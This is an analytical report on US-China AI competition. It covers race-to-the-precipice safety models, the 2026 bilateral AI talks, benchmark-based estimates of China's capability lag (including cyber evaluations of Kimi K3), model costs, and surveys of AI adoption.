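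### How a stated goal changes a rival's behaviour

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a common problem between states that can arise even when neither wants a conflict. One government takes a step to make itself safer, a second feels less safe and responds, and the first sees the response as proof that it was right to worry.

There are signs of such a spiral in AI. The State Council justified its 2017 plan partly by citing the AI strategies of the major developed countries, and NSCAI later justified its spending proposals partly by citing China's ambition. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American controls would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Some of them also thought Washington had sought talks on AI because it feared losing, particularly after China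 formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

The order of events doesn't prove that each step caused the next. China's science ministry had its own bureaucratic reasons to want a plan, and American chip-makers would have welcomed subsidies even if China had no AI goal. But the conditions for a spiral exist. Robert Jervis, who developed Herz's idea in the 1970s, argued that the security dilemma is worst when governments can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner fix them or break into someone else's network, so Beijing could see a programme like the one Trump ordered in June as offensive even if it was meant for defence.

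Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In this account, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this view in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it.

Critics of racing mainly reply that it makes the opponent more likely to race. The prisoner's dilemma compares Washington's options while holding Beijing's choice fixed. If Beijing responds to what Washington does, Washington may be choosing between both countries racing and both going more slowly, and the second could be better for the United States. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much China's pace responds to America's. If Chinese companies would push just as hard either way, American restraint would gain little.

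### The race model, step by step

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford, studied how competition affects safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They assumed that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything that matters. The version below uses the notation of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time and money, so the team's score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner that chose 0.8 would run a 20% risk of one.

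A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The variable *e* is "enmity", which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options. It can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ and win, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. Cutting safety is the better option whenever

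*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader can't raise its safety level above Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%. If the lead is 0.3 but enmity is only 0.5, the risk falls to 40%. Although the leader wins in all three cases, the follower makes the race dangerous just by being close behind.

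With two teams and full enmity, the risk averaged over all the capabilities they might draw is two in three when *μ* = 1. It falls to about 42% when *μ* = 2, because skill then counts for more relative to cutting corners. Halving enmity while leaving *μ* at 1 has the same effect. Adding teams can raise the risk, since the best two are likely to be closer in capability.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the more teams know about capabilities, the greater the danger. Fudenberg and Koh found nearly the opposite in a 2026 model, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The difference probably comes from timing. Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to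 decide how much to cut safety. Firms that choose repeatedly can use the information to check whether the other is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a low risk of disaster sustains endless racing while a high risk rules it out, so a race can limit itself if everyone sees the danger.

Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices followed from fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits. But the preregistered comparison of risk levels did not produce the expected result, and participants' general appetite for risk did not explain their choices. A laboratory game is also very different from government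 decision-making, though the fear of falling behind also appears in Washington's strategy documents.

### Where the model fits the two countries badly

The biggest problem is that the model's teams each set their own safety level, whereas companies, rather than Trump or Xi, decide how long to test an AI system. An American company's closest rivals are mostly other American companies. If OpenAI cuts testing because Anthropic is about to release a system, the gap that matters is between those two companies, and a wider American lead over China wouldn't remove the pressure. Work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, also summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

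Governments can require every domestic firm to meet the same safety standard, so that none gains by cutting corners. They can also refuse to do so on the grounds that foreign firms wouldn't follow the standard. Such a refusal is the main way the rivalry between countries could affect safety inside a company.

The AI race may have more than one winner. If AI is more like electricity than a decisive weapon, a country that comes second can still get most of the benefit. China's emphasis on spreading AI through its factories makes more sense on that assumption. Enmity between the two countries would also matter less, because the loser would be less badly off.

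The model also assumes that a disaster harms everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip precautions move faster and save money, but they alone bear any setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that buyers discover the carelessness and reject the product, which gives companies a reason to be careful even in a close race. This deterrent works for failures like a chatbot leaking medical records, but much less well for a disaster large enough to leave no customers.

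Making AI safer does not always slow its development. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Safety and speed conflict most when precautions, such as long tests for rare but serious failures, delay a release without improving the product.

The central result is still useful because the formula explains why a shrinking lead might worry people who don't care which country wins. But it shouldn't be used to estimate the probability of disaster from a benchmark chart.

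### Is the goal a threat?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts, and it called China's use of AI at home a "chilling precedent" for individual liberty. If China led in AI, set the standards and supplied the equipment, other governments could end up with Chinese surveillance systems and Chinese rules for using them. China's 2017 plan is also not purely commercial, since one of its main tasks is to link civilian and military AI.

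In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge accepted that China's goals reflected a real change in strategy. But they worried that talking about a race had dangers separate from those of the race itself. Officials and executives who believe they are in a race may neglect safety and public debate even when no rival is close behind, and such talk can start a real race. In the late 1950s, American politicians similarly warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

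Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence of a Chinese government race to AGI or superintelligence of the kind many Americans described. China's planning documents mostly support this argument, since they put far more weight on using AI than on AGI.

One reply is that Beijing's intentions matter less than they did. Chow reported estimates that the American lead was three years or more in 2022 and had seemingly shrunk to weeks by July 2026. The gap depends heavily on the test, but if Chinese companies are anywhere near that close, they can put pressure on American laboratories whatever Beijing intends. It is also true that a government with a secret programme wouldn't announce it, but that applies equally to any country, so it can't be the main argument.

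This reply supports the race model better than it supports the usual race rhetoric. If the pressure comes from Moonshot and Alibaba, the State Council's 2030 goal is the wrong thing to be alarmed by. AI companies that would rather not comply with state safety laws also benefit when the federal government treats those laws as a handicap against foreign rivals. The claim could still be true, but because it is convenient for these companies, it deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets.

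The case for concern is strongest for particular uses, such as surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. These would be worrying even if China stayed in second place, since an army doesn't need the world's best model to do harm. China's ambition to become the main innovation centre is weak evidence of hostile intent, because several American presidents have wanted the same for their own country.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that racing would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. The 2026 talks are an early test of this claim.

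### The autumn 2026 talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump. The Biden administration had held a similar meeting in Geneva in 2024.

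The written commitments date from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) list the same three commitments: a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, a further exchange in or before November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Together they form the seventh of the eight items on China's list.

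According to the American list, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's English version still calls it AI. The difference has no obvious practical effect, but it shows that the two accounts of the meeting differ even on a point that is easy to check.

The White House didn't define what counts as an incident for the channel, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Neither list contains a limit on training, testing or deploying any model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported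 no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. In the race model, such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't make either side less eager to win.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed. Trump used the visit to reject global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

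A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more ambitious account, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This would go well beyond the November 2024 understanding, in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House put that understanding in writing, while Bessent described the new one in an interview. Neither government has explained how the new one would work, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that someone wrote the rules the system follows.

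The truce did not cover trade in chips. The day after the leaders met, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce.

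## Controlled tests of American and Chinese models

In the race model, the danger depends on how close the follower is, and in 2026 published estimates of the American lead ranged from weeks to most of a year. Controlled tests are the best evidence on the size of the lead, because every model gets the same tasks under similar conditions. They show fairly clearly which of two models does better on those tasks. Converting the difference into months requires a statistical model and several decisions about what to count, and those decisions cause most of the disagreement.

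### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five domains and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 a day before V4, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
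| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
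| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

A held-out test keeps its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. CAISI wrote PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2 has a "semi-private" set, which is slightly less secure because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

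V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but did much worse on the cyber test and both held-out tests. In December 2025, CAISI had reported a similar pattern for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one set of competition problems (93.1% to 91.8%) but much lower on a set of hacking exercises (40.0% to 73.5%).

To combine results like these, CAISI borrows item response theory from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

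*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A program estimates *θ* and *δ* by searching for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. CAISI weights the five domains equally, then weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. For the chart that shows the lag, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to place older models on the same scale.

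The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal *e*^(*θ* − *δ*). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales *θ* in its published scores so that a 200-point increase triples the odds.

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 99%, and a casual user might not notice the difference.

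The raw percentages don't show the factor of 12.5. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, scores of 79% and 46% give an odds ratio of only 4.4. A benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve easily with tasks that neither can solve, which brings their average scores closer together. The formula also simplifies by giving each model a single ability level for everything from geometry to hacking, although V4 was plainly better at geometry.

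Finally, CAISI determines when American models were at V4's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models. The horizontal distance between the two lines gives the usual lag, which is also about eight months.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. V4's estimated lag was therefore either two months or eight, depending on who chose the tests.

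CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the next major Chinese release, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 came out in June and GPT-5.2 the previous December, a lag of about six months, which is two months shorter than V4's. Some of that improvement may come from a change of tests, because the July suite did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests.

### Points and months on the Epoch Capabilities Index

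Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is related to CAISI's, but Epoch estimates both how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply its scores rise as models improve. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark. The scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that topped the index in that period was American.

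Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a seven-month lag is about eight points. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, eight points would have been a lag of 16 months. China's lag in months can therefore shrink even if the gap in points does not, because the whole field has sped up.

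Another figure from Epoch AI shows how much the conversion between points and months can vary. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which have mostly been Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months or eight points, which would imply progress of 24 points a year. But Epoch compares those eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Faster progress can't fully explain the difference, so the way of counting months probably matters too.

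In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 162.5 points. Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model with 157.3, followed by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max with 156.4 and an August update of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 155.2. The 5.2-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 is about four and a half months at the usual rate of improvement.

The American score then jumped to 174, which Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, reported for Claude Fable 5.2. That is about the top of the range that Epoch's earlier trend had allowed for that date. The other model at the top of the index is GPT-6.2 Astra, as Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported in 2026. The record rose 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, twice the old rate. If that pace continued, an eight-point gap would equal only three and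 a half months of progress.

The gap between 174 and K3's 157.3 is nearly 17 points, the widest in some time, but the comparison is unfair to China. K3 dates from July, and the September data can't include later models such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A lag also grows with each month until the follower releases a better model. American models passed K3's score in February or March, so K3 was about five months behind when Moonshot announced it and eight or nine months behind when Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

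### Why other measures show near-parity

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports much smaller gaps. It cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led by 2.7% in March, and a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where users type in a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. If the top model were rated 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and users would prefer its answer about 56% of the time.

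That is a small lead, but the percentage is a poor measure of it because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any predicted vote, and the same 40-point lead would become 1.6%. Voters also tend to ask everyday questions that any good model can answer. They can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they seldom run a large program to see if it works.

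Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap between American and Chinese models averaged 10% to 15% over the year to mid-2026, then fell to 9% in May and a record-low 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The article links the June figure to GLM-5.2's rise to the top of a ranking for agentic coding and to two Chinese entries in LiveBench, a set of public tests. The gap probably did narrow, since Chinese models also gained on the ECI over those months, but its size is harder to interpret because a percentage gap depends heavily on the test's difficulty. V4 was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME-2025, where V4's score was already close to the maximum, and more than 40% behind on PortBench.

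Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scores them on an index out of 100. In July, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the index's weight. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) objected that the weights are chosen by hand and don't reflect how hard each test is. But scaling01 thought the rankings matched users' experience well and called the index a measure of "everyday usefulness".

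That seems a fair description of all three measures. They are relevant to applied AI, where a model that does nearly as well on common tasks is often good enough. Harder tests are better evidence for the claim that the United States has the most capable models. Some Chinese experts describe the gap similarly. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

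### Kimi K3 on different tests

Kimi K3 is the best case for comparing the measures, because so many people tested it within days of its announcement on 16 July.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | American models | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's 35 benchmarks | Beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, Claude Fable 5 on 12 | Fable 5 ahead on most | None claimed |
| Artificial Analysis index | Third | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ahead | 1.2 to 1.6 months (scaling01) |
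| ECI | 157.3 | 162.5 for Fable 5 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ExploitBench | 32%, no complete exploits in 41 tasks | Complete exploits in 20 of 41 | No estimate |
| Simulated network attack | Step 17 of 32 on average | Step 28.5 of 32 on average | No estimate |

The ECI range is based on K3's score falling between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. scaling01 got the same range from a preliminary K3 score of 155.5, so Epoch's later, higher score did not change the range.

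The cyber results are from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint exercise by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each stage of an attack. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 made progress on many of the flaws but never reached that stage, while the strongest models reached it on about half.

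The simulated network has around 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded six or seven times. The network has no defenders, so K3's one success shows only that it could break into a small, poorly protected company if someone gave it a way in. Both institutes called the assessment preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone.

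K3 did best at building web pages, coming first in Arena's web-design ranking, ahead of Fable 5. scaling01 placed it level with Fable 5 at writing fast code for graphics chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Whether China had caught up depended on the use, so a software company choosing a model for its website and a government worried about hackers could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

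### How far to trust the tests

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. That is a real weakness, but developers can train on a benchmark that everyone can inspect. CAISI's choices also suggest that it wasn't trying to make Chinese models look bad. It chose its benchmarks before seeing V4's results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

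Test secrecy doesn't explain the whole gap either, since V4 scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Chinese models may do better on well-known benchmarks partly because of contamination (test answers in their training data), but long practical tasks seem to be harder for them whether or not the tasks are secret.

Other testers have found similar lags. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that in 70 narrow cyber tests by Britain's institute, GLM-5.2 and V4 matched closed models that were four to seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Because Britain is an American ally, a private source is a useful check. Epoch's index puts V4 just below GPT-5, which makes it at least eight and a half months behind. The two methods are not fully independent because they share some public benchmarks, but they are unlikely to both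 be badly wrong in the same direction.

A better criticism is that V4 was probably not China's best model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and it scored 151.0 on the ECI to V4's 149.2, which implies a lag of about five to six and a half months. The margins of error overlap, so the order could be wrong. Still, the eight-month estimate fits DeepSeek in April 2026 better than it fits China as a whole.

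Developers have more freedom than CAISI to choose flattering tests. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3, 24 tested vision or agents. None tested cyber capabilities or working with very long texts, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark. American companies also choose their own tests, so their launch-day charts deserve the same caution.

#### Models that few people can use

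Public rankings also leave out some of the strongest American models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted who could use it. According to scaling01, who estimated the model's ECI score at 161, Anthropic employees could use it from 24 February. Counting Mythos from that date would lengthen K3's lag by only nine days, because a public OpenAI model passed K3's level on 5 March.

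The effect on the present gap in points could be much larger. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained their next models and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra later scored 169 on the ECI, which at least shows that American laboratories would have a better model that year than those K3 competed with in July. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, though a company that publishes the weights of its best models gains less from waiting.

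Models with different restrictions can have the same capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work. CAISI switches off this kind of safeguard when it measures American models' capabilities. Its results therefore show what the models can do, but an ordinary customer who asked for the same cyberattack would often be refused. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

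#### Which country a model belongs to

Epoch assigns a model to the country of the organisation that made it. This is usually simple, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch has listed its models as American and British in one dataset and as only American in another. The choice has little effect on China's lag. If Gemini 3 Pro didn't count as American, GLM-5.2's lag would shorten by about three weeks, because Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and the next American model to pass GLM-5.2's score came out on 11 December.

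The label also doesn't show how much each country's developers rely on the other's work. Part of a Chinese model's score may come from distillation of American models, and American developers can study and build on Chinese models whose weights are public. A benchmark measures the finished model and can't separate these contributions.

### Cost per task

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. DeepSeek's V4 did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much worse on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token. V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

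List prices alone could not settle which model was cheaper to use. V4 cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. If both used the same number of tokens and got no discount for reusing earlier input, V4 would be cheaper only on tasks with at least about as many output tokens as input tokens. But one model may need twice as many tokens as another to reach the same answer. CAISI therefore measured the full cost of tasks that both models solved.

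The price gap is much wider at the top of the market. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so its output costs more than 11 times as much as V4's. It also uses many output tokens. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model at the time, but averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task.

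A price of $27 is cheap for a security audit that would take a specialist two days, but expensive for a customer-service reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommended Fable 5.2 for long or difficult work but thought that for most purposes it would not be appreciably better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

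The American lead is therefore worth most to customers with hard problems and large budgets. For other customers, a Chinese model that is half a year behind can be a sensible purchase if it is cheaper for the task in question. V4's results suggest that it is cheaper more often than not, though by a smaller margin than its reputation implies.

### How long catching up might take

All the lags given so far are backward-looking. The forward-looking lag, the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's best American score, can only be forecast.

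scaling01 estimated both in July. The trend lines for the two countries' best models gave a backward-looking lag of about six months. The same Chinese line would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forward-looking lag was longer because Chinese scores were rising more slowly than American ones. The forecast also used K3's preliminary score. Its later score was nearly two points higher, so Chinese models may get to 161 somewhat sooner.

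The long-run forecast depends on the choice of index. Extrapolating from past trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on the ECI. Both forecasts are based on a few years of data, and a single strong release can change either of them.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 increases the uncertainty. If the best Chinese score rose from K3's 157.3 at 14 points a year, it would reach 174 in September 2027, between ten and eleven months after Fable 5.2's release. If it rose as fast as the American record did between June and November, it would reach 174 in February 2027, three and a half months after the release. The test results don't show which rate is more likely.

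The rate depends partly on compute. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need 12 or more if it loses access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late. Six extra months would be longer than K3's lag when Moonshot announced it.

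## Surveys and usage records of people and firms

Most office work doesn't need the best model, so the claim that the US and China are roughly matched in applied AI depends mainly on how many people and firms use the models they have. Surveys of this use have produced contradictory results.

In early 2024, the research company Coleman Parkes surveyed 1,600 decision makers worldwide for SAS, an American data analytics software company. In China, 83% said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% in the United States, according to SAS's *Global Market Research*. But 24% of respondents in the United States said their organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19% in China.

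A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found that AI use was almost equal in Greater China (56%) and North America (57%). *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these surveys and concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in spreading AI.

### Who answered, and what counted as use

SAS's survey excluded organisations with fewer than 500 staff. Its respondents made decisions about generative AI strategy or data analytics, according to MarTech's *China leads the world in generative AI use*. Managers whose job is to introduce AI have an obvious reason to say their organisation uses it, and SAS has an interest in publicising that most large companies already do. Only 9% of respondents said they were extremely familiar with their organisation's adoption of generative AI, so many of the answers were probably guesses.

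Much of what the survey counted as use was also very light. Telecoms companies used generative AI more often than those in any other industry surveyed, but only 29% of them reported using it daily to some extent. In manufacturing the figure was 16%.

The American lead in full implementation may be due to chance. With random samples, a gap of 24% to 19% would need about 500 respondents in each country to be statistically significant. SAS surveyed 1,600 respondents across more than 20 countries, so it is unlikely to have had 500 in both the US and China. The 18-point Chinese lead in use is too large to attribute to chance, but it could still come from differences in who agreed to answer or in what they thought "using" meant.

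CSIS describes McKinsey's figures as shares of organisations, but they seem to count the respondents' own habits. In Greater China, 25% used AI regularly for work only and 31% for both work and personal purposes, a total of 56%. In North America, the figures were 15% and 42%, a total of 57%. If these are figures for individuals, the survey found that similar shares of business people in the two regions used AI at work, which is weak evidence of how far their companies had adopted it.

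### A representative survey gives a much lower figure

The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses about AI every two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses used AI, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Almost two years earlier, SAS had reported that 65% of American organisations used it.

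Company size explains much of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper based on the same Census survey, reports that 18% of firms use AI. The rate rises to 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employees, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%. Even these firms, which are among the most likely in the country to use AI, reported less use than SAS's American sample as a whole.

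Survey results also depend on the wording of the question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting. Judging by a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025 and about 18% did at the end of the year. Some of that increase was real, but some came from the change in wording.

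Workers report more AI use than their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Firms that said they used AI employed 32% of workers, and presumably not all of those workers used it. If both surveys are right, at least 9% of all workers used AI at firms that reported not using it.

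China has no published equivalent of the Census survey. People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) gives the nearest official figure, reporting that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by June 2026. That is higher than the American 18%, but it excludes small manufacturers, shops, restaurants and other services. It also covers AI of any kind, so a camera that spots scratches on a phone case probably counts.

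China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter, cites data from the market research company IDC in which AI's penetration of Chinese industry rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a single year. This is hard to believe, because factories rarely change that fast. The industry ministry's figure for larger manufacturers at the end of 2025 was just over 30%, so either small factories were well ahead of large ones or, more likely, IDC was measuring something else.

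### More than 700 million Chinese users

The latest official count of individual users comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that has surveyed Chinese internet use since 1997. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported that more than 700 million people in China, just over 50% of the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026. CNNIC counted 249 million users at the end of 2024 and 515 million in June 2025. By December 2025 there were 602 million, or 42.8% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026).

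More than half of the increase since 2024 came in the first six months of 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. The total is an estimate rather than a direct count. This is clear in the Chinese announcement, where Wang (2026), *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, uses the phrase 据测算 ("by calculation"), but not in Xinhua's English version.

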